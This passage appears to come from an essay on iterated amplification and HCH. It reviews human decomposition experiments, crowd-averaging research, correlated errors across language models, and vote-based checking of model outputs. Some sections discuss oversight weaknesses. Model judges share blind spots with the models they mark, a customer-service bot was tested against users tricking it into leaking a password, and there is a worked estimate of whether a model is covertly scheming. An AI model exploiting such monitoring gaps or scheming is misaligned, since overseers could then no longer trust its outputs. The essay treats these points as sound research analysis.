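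Ought (2020) reported one such experiment. An expert on its staff read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then wrote an argument for the claim, made up of several subclaims, each with quotations from the review to support it. A second expert picked out quotations that counted against the argument. Participants who had not read the review each judged a single step, giving the probability that a subclaim was true given the quotations, or that the main claim was true if all the subclaims were.

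The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. An argument passed only if every step passed, the same strict rule as in the 40-node tree. With the settings that worked best, participants accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69 per cent. When they saw only the claim, accuracy with the best settings was 55 per cent. The method caught bad arguments, but a simpler version with quotations and no subclaims reached 65 per cent, and Ought could not tell whether the extra level of subclaims had helped.

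The result also depended heavily on how Ought used the judgements, because people disagreed widely about the same step. Each step had at least four judges, and Ought had to decide which of their probabilities to use. The 69 per cent accuracy came from taking roughly the lowest probability and rejecting the step if it was below 23 per cent. When Ought instead took the middle one and required 75 per cent, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, no better than with no evidence. Ought chose the best settings after seeing the data, so even the 69 per cent is probably too high. The arguments had about four steps on average.

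The best setting in effect gave the most sceptical judge a veto. It worked because participants tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average judgement was above 50 per cent even when the claim was false.

Ought also looked at individual mistakes, using a setting between the two extremes. Judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases they had failed to notice that some evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that he was glad because of the politics. He was in fact glad about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not object, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review mentions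 the gap. As in the transit tree, the omission is hard to see because there is nothing on the page to disagree with.

Twelve true claims failed, and in eight cases the expert who had built the argument was partly to blame. Better judges would not have fixed this, because the fault was in how the expert had split up the argument.

Wei Dai said afterwards that the experiments did not seem very conclusive. Ought had talked about running more, but he could find no later report, so he asked what had happened and what it implied for this approach to alignment. Ought went on to build Elicit, a research assistant made out of language models. Stuhlmüller later described Elicit as the natural continuation of Ought's work with human participants, because language models had made it possible to study decomposition on practical tasks, like answering a scientific question from the literature.

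This doesn't answer Dai's second question. Another researcher suggested that failure in such experiments would have meant little. In his view, Ought had chosen very hard goals, such as getting people who haven't read a textbook to solve its hardest exercise, because success would have supported an argument for safety. A small group could fail at that even if a much larger tree would succeed. Stuhlmüller's own doubts were about the easier examples. He thought his early presentations were somewhat misleading because they showed people splitting up ordinary problems like rough numerical estimates. For problems far beyond the human's own ability, the human would have to specify general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seemed to him harder to get right.

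### Summaries of summaries

In the largest of these projects, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The project is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. A program cut each book into passages, about 200 for an average book. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of ten to thirteen of those summaries, and continued until it had a single summary of the book. People taught the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. At each step, they worked from the text to be summarised and some summaries of what came earlier.

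To test the result, the team had two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 in full. Each labeller wrote a summary and rated the model's attempts. The two agreed nearly 80 per cent of the time about which of the model's summaries were better. That is much more encouraging than the scatter in Ought's data, but the conditions were easier. The labellers were extensively trained, had read the whole book, and only had to say which summaries were better. When labellers judged higher steps of the tree, where they saw only other summaries, they agreed less often if those summaries were muddled.

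More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received six points out of seven, but on average its summaries were considerably worse than the ones people wrote. They also scored lower than the separate steps that produced them. Wu and colleagues put this down to errors that accumulate from level to level. The design made this worse because labellers judged each summary against the summaries below it and not against the book, so they treated a mistake at one level as part of the story at every level above.

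In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model misread the request as a marriage proposal. Other information was lost without anyone making an identifiable mistake. A novel may show resentment building through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so even perfect summaries of every chapter would leave out the book's main theme.

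In an HCH tree, H uses judgement to split questions, answer them and combine the answers. The project tested only answering and combining, because no person decided how to split the books.

| Experiment | Who split the task | What each person saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The players | The whole problem and all earlier notes | 4 of 40 problems solved |
| Film reviews | Ought's experts | One step of an argument | 69% accuracy with the best settings, 55% with others |
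| Book summaries | A program | One passage or group of summaries, with some earlier summaries | Well below human summaries on average |

HCH needs people who see only their own question and decide how to split it. None of the three experiments met both conditions.

### What would change if the participants were copies

In some ways the results understate how well HCH would work. The relay players had to interpret strangers' abbreviations and coding habits, whereas a copy of H would read notes in his own style. Ought's judges may have had different ideas of what counts as a "progressive stance", while copies of one judge would have shared the same idea. Some of the disagreement in the data probably comes from differences like these and would vanish in a tree of copies.

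Some of the difficulty, however, doesn't come from differences between people. The player who faced the ten-page document compared the relay to returning to one's own project after a break. Anyone who hasn't written down what to do next has to spend time working it out again, even from his own notes. And the 41 players missed the bug because they had too little time to understand the code, so 41 copies of any one of them would probably have missed it too.

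In other ways the results are too optimistic about copies of one person. A hundred programmers together know more mathematics than any one of them, and a problem that stumped one could pass to another who recognised it. Wu and colleagues often had a second labeller comment on the first one's work. Ought's best results depended on the most sceptical person in each group, but copies would all be equally sceptical.

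A small calculation shows how much this last point could matter. Suppose a false claim rests on one bad step, and one judge in four would notice the fault. If four different judges look at the step and any of them can reject it, they catch the fault with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. Four copies of a judge picked at random catch it 25 per cent of the time. Now suppose a true claim rests on four sound steps, and a judge wrongly rejects one sound step in ten. With four different judges at every step there are sixteen chances of a wrong rejection, and the claim fails about 81 per cent of the time. With copies of one judge there are only four chances, and it fails about 34 per cent of the time. (This treats wrong rejections as independent, except between copies at the same step.)

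The copies therefore accept more true claims and also more false ones. Which group is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, and the mixed group does better by that standard. This is again the difference between random and shared error, but with an effect that a simple majority vote hides. If one doubter is enough to reject a step, a group whose members make different mistakes also rejects more correct steps.

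OpenAI's team briefly had each labeller write several summaries of one passage at different lengths, but gave up the practice after finding that the summaries came out much alike. The labellers remembered their first attempts, so this informal observation doesn't show what they would have written if they had started fresh. But it fits the expectation that a second opinion from the same person adds little.

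### Why nobody can run the real test

If one person works on every node of a tree, only the first node she works on is a fair test, because she remembers what she has read. After reading the question at the top, she still knows it when she reaches a subquestion, whereas a copy in HCH would not. A tree of 40 nodes therefore needs 40 people if everyone is to see only one part of it.

Ought had this problem, which it calls "information contamination", even with a pool of participants, because the pool was too small to avoid giving one person several steps of the same argument. It asked people whether an earlier step had influenced them, and excluded the judgements of those who said yes. This precaution is sensible but limited, because people can't always tell what they would have thought if they had known less. It's also unclear whether the influence helps or hurts. Someone who knows the main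 question can give a more useful answer to a subquestion, but someone who has already accepted one step may be reluctant to reject the next.

An experimenter could try to make the person forget earlier turns by having her switch between many trees. Suppose she works on 40 unrelated trees of 40 nodes each and changes trees after every ten-minute turn. That would take 1,600 turns, or about 267 hours (nearly seven weeks of full-time work). She would still return to every tree more than once a working day, and would soon recognise them all.

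Easier experiments could test part of what matters. For example, one person could run a relay alone, leaving each problem for a week between turns. This would show how useful someone's notes are to the same person later, and comparing the results with those of the original relay would suggest how much of the difficulty came from working with strangers. A reader of the relay report asked about this comparison. The solo version would make the notes look somewhat more useful than they are, because the person would remember things she hadn't written down.

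OpenAI's labellers came closer to filling several nodes. During part of the project, one person worked through consecutive passages from the start of a book. This saved time because the labeller already knew what had happened earlier, but it also gave labellers more context than the model they were training had. Wu and colleagues later listed the arrangement as a mistake.

A third possibility is to choose very similar participants and train them from one manual. They would misunderstand each other less often, though they would still know different things. Language models avoid the memory problem because each copy can start from the same state and be given only its own question, but they are not copies of a particular person.

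### What ordinary organisations suggest

The sceptic who raised the example of the business owner and his lawyer thinks the answer was available without experiments. Companies have to split up intellectual work every day, they have strong financial reasons to do it well, and in his experience they do it badly. He accepts that some work divides neatly, as on assembly lines and in competitive markets with interchangeable products. But if amplification is to be a main route to safe AI, people must be able to split nearly every problem and subproblem, and a single one they cannot split may spoil the result. He took the relay as confirmation of what he had expected.

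An engineer in the discussion explained why design work is hard to divide. On his projects, about ten people spent much of their time explaining things to each other. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to use a different algorithm, and sometimes the best solution to a chip problem was to notice that the customer needed something else. He was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed, because none of them would have understood enough of the project to see such connections.

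Dai objected that the members of real organisations, unlike the copies in HCH, want different things and must be paid, which limits how much coordination an organisation can afford. He pointed to economic theories of why firms exist and where markets waste resources. Most of these theories assume that people have conflicting interests, and without that conflict most of the waste would disappear. On this view, the failures of companies are weak evidence about a tree of unpaid copies who all want to answer the question.

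The sceptic replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people where hardly anyone tried to take undue credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, but they spent hours every week negotiating rules about who could do what. They stopped when they agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The negotiations had taken so long because the housemates had to find out how much an activity mattered to one person and how much it burdened the others.

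This is a good answer to the first half of Dai's objection. Shared aims remove the temptation to mislead, but the copies still have to pass information to each other. A copy of H who has spent a day with the city's maintenance records knows things that the copy above him does not, and he has to summarize them in a short report without knowing which details will matter.

The second half is harder to answer from experience, because no organisation has had free labour. The sceptic argued that if extra coordinators were very useful, companies would already spend much more of their budgets on them. But he acknowledged that companies might hire too few, because managers do the hiring and may not want rivals for their influence. Dai thought that work that is only detailed and expensive needn't be a serious obstacle for an unlimited tree. He was also sceptical of HCH, but he wanted to hear why aligned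 copies and endless labour wouldn't be enough.

One of the sceptic's reasons was that more labour could make some failures worse. Somewhere in a huge tree, a copy may ignore his question and instead report, with an argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is persuasive, the copy above passes it on whether or not it is correct. A larger tree produces more such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those that copies of H find hardest to resist. Nobody has measured how often this would happen, but this failure doesn't depend on conflicting interests, and identical readers make it more likely.

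The relay fits somewhere between the two positions. Its players were volunteers who all wanted to solve the same problem, so conflicting interests can't explain why they struggled. But labour was scarce. One reader suggested having one in every few players only organise the notes, and an unlimited tree could assign any number of copies to that. Each copy would still have only ten minutes to read a ten-page document, so the copies would have to divide up the reading and someone would have to combine what they had understood.

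## Whether copies catch each other's mistakes

In the 40-node tree, voting removed random errors but not shared ones. The value of extra copies therefore depends on how much a person's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Psychologists have measured this variation by asking people the same question more than once, and AI researchers have made similar measurements on language models.

### Asking the same person again

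In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked without warning for a second, different guess, from some people immediately and from the others three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging in somebody else's guess, and a second guess after three weeks helped about a third as much.

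Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, looked for a way to get this benefit without the wait. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. Some students were then told to assume their first date was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to choose a second date. Others gave two best estimates. According to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, averaging the two dates improved accuracy by 4.1 per cent for students who used the technique and by only 0.3 per cent for those who didn't.

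That comparison may make the technique look better than it is. Someone who gives the same date twice gains nothing from averaging, and people who have to argue against their first answer are less likely to repeat it. The two groups do equally well on measures of accuracy that don't depend on how many people repeat themselves. The basic effect has stronger support. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite eight papers that found it, including their own and one from 1932, and Fiechter and Kornell (2021) note that other researchers have replicated the benefit of a delay. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) think waiting probably helps because people forget their first guess and the facts behind it, so the error in the second guess is more independent of the error in the first.

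In the largest study, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed about 1.2 million guesses of how many pearls were in a giant champagne glass. Visitors to the Dutch company Holland Casino made the guesses in a competition between 2013 and 2015. Averaging several guesses from one person improved accuracy, especially if time had passed between them. But averaging many guesses from one person was hardly ever better than averaging two guesses from different people. Van Dolder concluded that if two people have two projects to assess, both should estimate both projects instead of taking one each. This takes the same number of estimates but gives each project two independent views.

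### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose H forecasts how many passengers a new tram line will carry each day. His error has three parts: an optimism common to everyone who makes such forecasts, a bias of his own, and noise that changes from one day to the next. Let B be the size of the common bias, S the typical size of a personal bias and N the typical size of the noise. If the parts are independent, the average of n forecasts by one person has an expected squared error of

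B² + S² + N²/n,

and the average of one forecast each from n people has an expected squared error of

B² + (S² + N²)/n.

Adding forecasts from the same person reduces only the noise. Adding forecasts from other people also reduces the personal biases, but not the optimism they all share. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, similarly attribute the accuracy of crowds to members' random errors and individual biases partly cancelling out. The results below are for B at 2,000 passengers and S and N both at 6,000.

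| Forecasts averaged | Typical error (passengers a day) |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 8,700 |
| Ten from one person on different days | 6,600 |
| Any number from one person, at best | 6,300 |
| One each from two people | 6,300 |
| One each from ten people | 3,300 |
| Ten from copies of one person in the same state | 8,700 |

When S and N are equal, an unlimited number of forecasts from one person is as good as one forecast from each of two people. The casino result is close to this, which suggests that personal bias and noise contributed roughly equally to the guesses. If S is larger than N, two people do better than one person with any number of attempts.

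Another way to put it uses the correlation between two forecasts by the same person, ρ = S²/(S² + N²). Leaving aside the common bias, n such forecasts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at a half, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 and a million are worth almost exactly 2.

The last row of the table describes HCH, where the saved state makes the noise the same in every copy, so averaging can't cancel it. Averaging ten forecasts that a person makes over several weeks works better than averaging the forecasts of ten perfect copies of him. A copy has never seen the first forecast, so he isn't drawn towards it, while a person has to wait for that pull to fade. But the copy will still remember the same facts in the same order and arrive at the same number.

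Developers could bring back some variation by saving H's state on ten different mornings. They could also vary the instructions, telling some copies to assume that the first forecast is wrong and work out why. The Basel experiment suggests that this might help a little. Neither measure would give the copies facts that H never knew, and if personal bias is as large as noise, using H's state from any number of mornings would help no more than adding one other person.

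A group's accuracy also depends on how it combines its answers. In the casino data some guesses were far too high, and van Dolder and van den Assem found that the ordinary average overestimated the number of pearls by at least 346 per cent. It was more accurate than only 10 to 14 per cent of the individual guesses. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large numbers, did much better. For guesses of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the ordinary average is 37,000 and the geometric mean is 10,000. In HCH, H chooses which rule to use. If he always takes the ordinary average, he could put a thousand different people's estimates into the tree and still get an answer further from the truth than most of those estimates.

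These experiments are better evidence about voting and averaging than about checking. The participants estimated numbers, and averaging improves estimates when some are too high and others too low. A copy of H might instead read another copy's reasoning and notice a mistake. People often see flaws in arguments they could have made themselves, so copies may catch more of each other's mistakes than the averaging results suggest, provided H knows enough to recognise them.

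### A theorem about varied problem solvers

A well-known mathematical result seems to show that a varied group beats a group of the ablest individuals. Lu Hong and Scott Page published it in 2004, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a problem has a finite number of possible solutions and one of them is the best. A solver starts from some solution and improves it until he gets stuck. A group works as a relay in which each member starts where the last one stopped, and it finishes when no member can make any further improvement. The main assumptions are:

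- Everyone agrees on the value of each solution, and nobody ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, somebody in the population can improve on it.
- One type of solver has the best average result when working alone.

The theorem compares two groups of equal size, one drawn at random from the population and one made up of the best individual performers from a large pool. If the groups and the pool are big enough, the random group does better.

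Suppose there are four possible timetables for the tram line, worth 40, 60, 80 and 100. Cara can turn the first two into the timetable worth 80, but she gets stuck there. Dev can turn the 40 into the 60 and the 80 into the 100, but he gets stuck at 60. If each timetable is equally likely as a starting point, Cara alone averages 85 and Dev alone averages 80. Ten people exactly like Cara still average 85, because the second gets stuck where the first did. Cara and Dev together always reach 100. If half the population is like Cara and half is like Dev, a random group of ten almost certainly contains both types, while the ten best performers in a pool of a thousand will all be like Cara.

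The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial once its terms are spelled out. The third assumption guarantees that a group with every type of solver in it can't get stuck, and a large enough random group has every type. The group of top performers loses because the pool is so large that duplicates of a single solver fill all the places. If each type could appear only once, the best performers would be varied too, and the theorem would not show which group did better. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that an employer should prefer variety to ability.

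The duplicates make the theorem a poor guide to hiring, but HCH consists of duplicates. If copies of Cara only take over each other's finished timetables, the theorem's argument applies and extra copies add nothing. HCH may avoid this problem because its copies also divide the task, which the solvers in Hong and Page's model cannot do. Cara may be unable to improve the timetable as a whole but still see what to do when asked only about the gap between the 8:10 and the 8:40.

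The assumptions also limit how far the theorem supports the view that amplification needs several people. If nobody in the population ever thinks about wheelchairs, the third assumption fails and every group gets stuck in the same place. If one person in a thousand is like Dev, a random group of ten includes such a person about 1 per cent of the time. Finding someone known to see what Cara misses then helps far more than adding people at random. The first assumption excludes disagreements about value, such as how much a minute matters to a commuter in the neglected suburb.

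### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can copy language models exactly and compare their answers on thousands of questions. Most measurements so far have compared different models, so they bear on HCH only indirectly. If models from different companies tend to choose the same wrong answer to a question, copies of one model are unlikely to disagree about it much more than those models do.

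*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement on all questions would be misleading, because two accurate models agree mostly by being right. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. In a second data set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

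Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compare how much two models agree, c_obs, with how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64 per cent of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.4 per cent, so c_exp is about 0.644. If they agree on 75 per cent of the questions, κ is about 0.3. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, not just their final choices. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared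 each one with models from other developers in its band, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Some of this may come from the questions. If the official answer to a question is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, and this will happen most often to the most accurate models. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found that similarity increased only slightly with difficulty. They don't have a full explanation. Both papers rely mainly on multiple-choice tests, and mistakes in longer work may be more varied.

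More recent models still make the same mistakes in at least one field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but this is weak evidence that voting failed to extract knowledge the models had, because 15 random guessers would include a correct answer nearly 99 per cent of the time if the questions had four options. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), identified 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer to these questions ranged from about 23 per cent, the level expected from random guessing,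 to 100 per cent.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. A judge with no answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the two had scored 41 and 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A copy of H who reviews another copy's work is in the position of a judge identical to the model it is marking.

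Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to that model. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random. Part of the overlap is no doubt legitimate, because good judges should agree about who is unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models misjudge can't rely on another firm to correct the mistake.

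Differences between models also help in training, which is relevant to amplification's distillation step. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. The larger models improved more when the two models had made different mistakes beforehand. They also learned to answer some questions that they got wrong when trained on the official answers instead. By analogy, X may learn most from an H who is right where X is wrong, and there will be fewer such places as X comes to imitate H more closely.

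### Why voting worked on a million moves

The Towers of Hanoi result differs from this evidence, because copies of one model chose more than a million moves by vote without a mistake. To measure how far the copies shared their errors, Meyerson and colleagues had the model attempt the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice before the full run, and it got no step wrong both times. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found extensive overlap even between the errors of different models. The difference has more to do with the questions than with who answered them. The legal questions included tempting wrong answers, whereas most mistakes in the Towers of Hanoi task seem to have been lapses that a second attempt did not repeat.

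This was possible because every prompt included a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, along with the current position and the previous move. The model only had to work out what the strategy required next. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution, and they set out to test it separately from insight, which would mean thinking of the strategy.

The steps were also as small as they could be. If each sample had covered 100 moves with 99 per cent accuracy per move, only about 37 per cent of the samples would have been entirely correct. With 1,000 moves, the share would have been about one in 23,000, so a vote would almost never have included two correct samples. Because each sample covered one move, the correct answer appeared almost every time. It also had an exact form, so a program could count the votes without deciding whether two differently worded answers meant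 the same thing.

Finally, because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure the error rate on a sample of steps, choose the cheapest suitable model and work out how many votes it needed before paying for the full run. Nobody could do this for a question like "Which transit design is better?"

Even in this task, some errors were shared. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. When a program repaired badly formatted answers and counted them, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding those answers, and very long ones, removed much of the overlap. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording prompts if a task has more of these high-error steps, since a single one can ruin a long chain of work. They consider such shared errors an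 open problem in machine learning.

The experiment is the nearest thing to a tree of copies that anyone has run at this scale, because one model did every step and each copy saw only its own. No copy chose how to divide the work, but in a preliminary version the model does that too. Some copies propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals, until the pieces are small enough to answer. The early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but multiplication has one right answer, and textbooks already describe good ways to split it. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into such small steps, or that would take too much computation to divide.

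### When identical checkers help

Checking answers can do better than choosing the most popular one, which works only if the right answer is the most common. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have one model propose an answer and n identical checkers vote on whether to accept it. If fewer than k approve, the model proposes a new answer and the checkers vote again.

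In one test, a model had to find the positive value of p for which the roots of x² + px + 12 = 0 differ by exactly 1. The answer is 7, and the model usually got it right at first. When the user insisted that the answer was 5, the model's second reply was wrong 62 times out of 100. Copies of the same model then checked the replies, seeing only the problem and the final answer, without the user's objection. They approved about 21 per cent of the wrong answers and 73 per cent of the right ones. With six checkers, 15.6 per cent of 1,000 accepted replies were wrong, down from 62 per cent.

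A short calculation shows how such mediocre checkers can have this effect. If three approvals out of six are enough, a wrong answer gets through about 11 per cent of the time and a right one about 95 per cent. If 62 of 100 proposals are wrong, about 6.6 wrong answers and 36.1 right ones survive, so 15.5 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. (Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but their predictions match three.) In a second test, a customer service bot had to keep a password secret from a user trying to trick it. Checking reduced the share of replies that leaked the password from 22 to 3.2 per cent.

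Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as developers spend more on checking, provided that the proposal with the highest approval rate among checkers is safe. This condition can hold even when good answers are rare.

This condition fails if the copies share a blind spot. Suppose H's copies would approve a station design without lifts 90 per cent of the time, because it is cheap and he doesn't think about access, and a design with lifts 70 per cent of the time. If at least 80 of 100 checkers must approve, the design without lifts nearly always passes and the design with lifts passes about 2 per cent of the time. A larger panel with the same proportional threshold would reject the better design even more reliably. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible answers is enormous.

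Their figures also show that reducing failures takes more work when some bad answers are more persuasive than others. If all wrong answers to the mathematics problem were equally likely to pass, each tenfold reduction in failures would take about as much work as producing four extra unchecked answers. Allowing for differences between answers raises this to about ten, because the bad answers that survive are the ones the checkers find most convincing.

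The method needs checkers that sometimes disagree, so a hundred copies of H in the same state would do no better than one. A single copy might still be a useful checker if he could recognise the first copy's mistake. The mathematics test suggests one way to make this more likely, since the model caught its own errors when it no longer saw the remark that had caused them. In a tree of copies, the reviewer could likewise receive the first copy's answer without the argument that led to it. He would then avoid mistakes caused by that argument, but not those caused by what H already believes.

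### Questions of judgement

In their paper on automated safety research, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where anyone can verify success and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Choosing a move in the Towers of Hanoi is a crisp task, while judging whether an experiment on one model is relevant to the safety of another is a fuzzy one. In the transit tree, adding up steel quotations is crisp, and deciding whether a tram line in another city is a fair comparison is fuzzy.

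Bowkis and colleagues write that current methods for supervising AI by splitting tasks, including amplification and debate, assume that a single human can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. They expect some subtasks in safety research to remain judgement calls on which experts disagree. Decomposition could still help if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true.

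On such a question, a vote among copies of H measures how settled H's opinion is. If 98 of 100 copies accept the other city's tram line as a fair comparison, the developers learn that H is sure of it, which they could have learned by asking him. The vote may do harm by making a contested view look like a consensus. The disagreement among Ought's judges was a useful warning, and copies of one judge would not have produced it. When H sets the weight for the neglected suburb, there may be no correct value for the copies' errors to average out to.

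Judgements that share an assumption are also hard to combine, as with the reports that all relied on H's belief about tram tracks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing an aim of its own. Suppose the chance of scheming is initially 20 per cent, and that a safe model always produces a reassuring result while a scheming one does so half the time. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance to about 0.02 per cent. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that a false theory would make the results reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times higher than if the papers were independent.

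They expect this problem to be worse when AI systems do the research, because the systems may share weights, training data and training methods. In iterated amplification, H's assistants share all three by design, because each is a copy of X. If X learned in one round to treat that theory as settled, all of H's assistants would treat it as settled in the next.

Comparing reports two at a time can miss dependencies among their mistakes. Suppose three reports are each wrong half the time, and any two appear independent. Mistakes could still always come in pairs, so that either all three reports are right or exactly two are wrong. The majority would then be wrong three quarters of the time, more often than any single report. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can have dependencies that don't show up in any pair, and they know of no supervision method that handles these satisfactorily.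 An AI system could choose a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to trace, but everyone would then have to trust its choice.

For crisp steps, one person's instructions may be enough. Copies can repeat the work, a vote or a test can remove most of the errors, and the answer doesn't depend on whose copies they are. For fuzzy steps, another copy's answer adds little, and developers would do better to pay for somebody with different information or for evidence from outside the tree. Estimating the cost of the tram line involves both kinds of step. Copies of H could add up the figures from past projects almost perfectly, but if H only considers projects that finished on time, the estimate will be too low. One independent person who questioned the choice of projects would improve it more than a thousand copies checking the sums.

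Somebody also has to decide which steps need that second person. If H decides, he may treat the list of projects as routine, because it has never occurred to him that anyone would choose a different list.

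## Whether one person's judgement can be supplied and imitated at scale

A developer who wanted only H's judgement would still have to get it from a person with limited time. HCH assumes this problem away, but iterated amplification needs H to answer enough questions during training, and a model that can learn from those answers how he would answer the rest.

### How many answers H has to give

In the 2018 experiments, H produced little of the training data himself. Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, H′, to imitate him. Four processes ran side by side:

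1. H works through a sample of questions with help from X, and a program records every subquestion he asks, every reply he gets and his final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what H would ask or answer next.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with copies of X on many more questions.
4. X trains on the answers that H′ and its assistants produce.

X therefore learns from H only through H′. This saves H's time because H′'s task is much easier to learn than X's. For the permutation task, H′ only has to learn to halve the number of applications, while X has to learn to give the final position directly.

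A program played H, so the calls took none of a person's time. The table shows how long a person would need to answer them, assuming, for illustration, five minutes a call.

| Task | Calls to H | Hours at five minutes a call |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a variable from a list of definitions | 6,000 | 500 |
| Applying a permutation many times | 7,000 | 583 |
| Adding up the values that match a pattern | 10,000 | 833 |
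| Finding the label of a connected group | 20,000 | 1,667 |
| Finding the shortest route through a network | 24,000 | 2,000 |

One person could do this in between three months and a year of full-time work. Without the division of labour it would be impractical, because models that learned the same tasks from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. At five minutes each, ten million examples would take one person more than 400 working years.

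Christiano and colleagues warned that realistic tasks would probably need many more calls than their toy tasks, which were easy to split. If the transit question needed a hundred times as many as the permutation task, H would be busy for about 29 years. They also expected that imitating H on such tasks might take a high-quality language model. Such models now exist, and they may need fewer examples because they have already learned a lot about how people ask and answer questions. But with fewer answers from H, H′ would have to rely more on what it learned elsewhere.

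H has to keep answering questions throughout training because X keeps changing. The replies he receives from X are nonsense at the start and later become reports that he might not have been able to write himself, so H′ has to keep learning how he responds to them. A person who answers questions for a year will also change his mind about some of them, so his answers from December will reflect slightly different judgement than those from January.

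Developers usually avoid these problems by hiring more people. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors in 2022. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined datasets with between 84 and 380 contributors each. But the work was divided very unevenly. In the largest dataset, one person wrote more than 38,000 of the roughly 400,000 examples, well above the 24,000 calls in the hardest toy task. Each example was only a short sentence, but this shows that one person can supply that many judgements when each takes little thought.

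### Writing principles instead of answers

H could save far more time by writing down his principles and letting a model apply them. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticised and revised its own answers using a short list of principles. A model also used the principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful, work contractors would otherwise have done. People still compared answers for helpfulness. One person could write such a list of principles in a few days.

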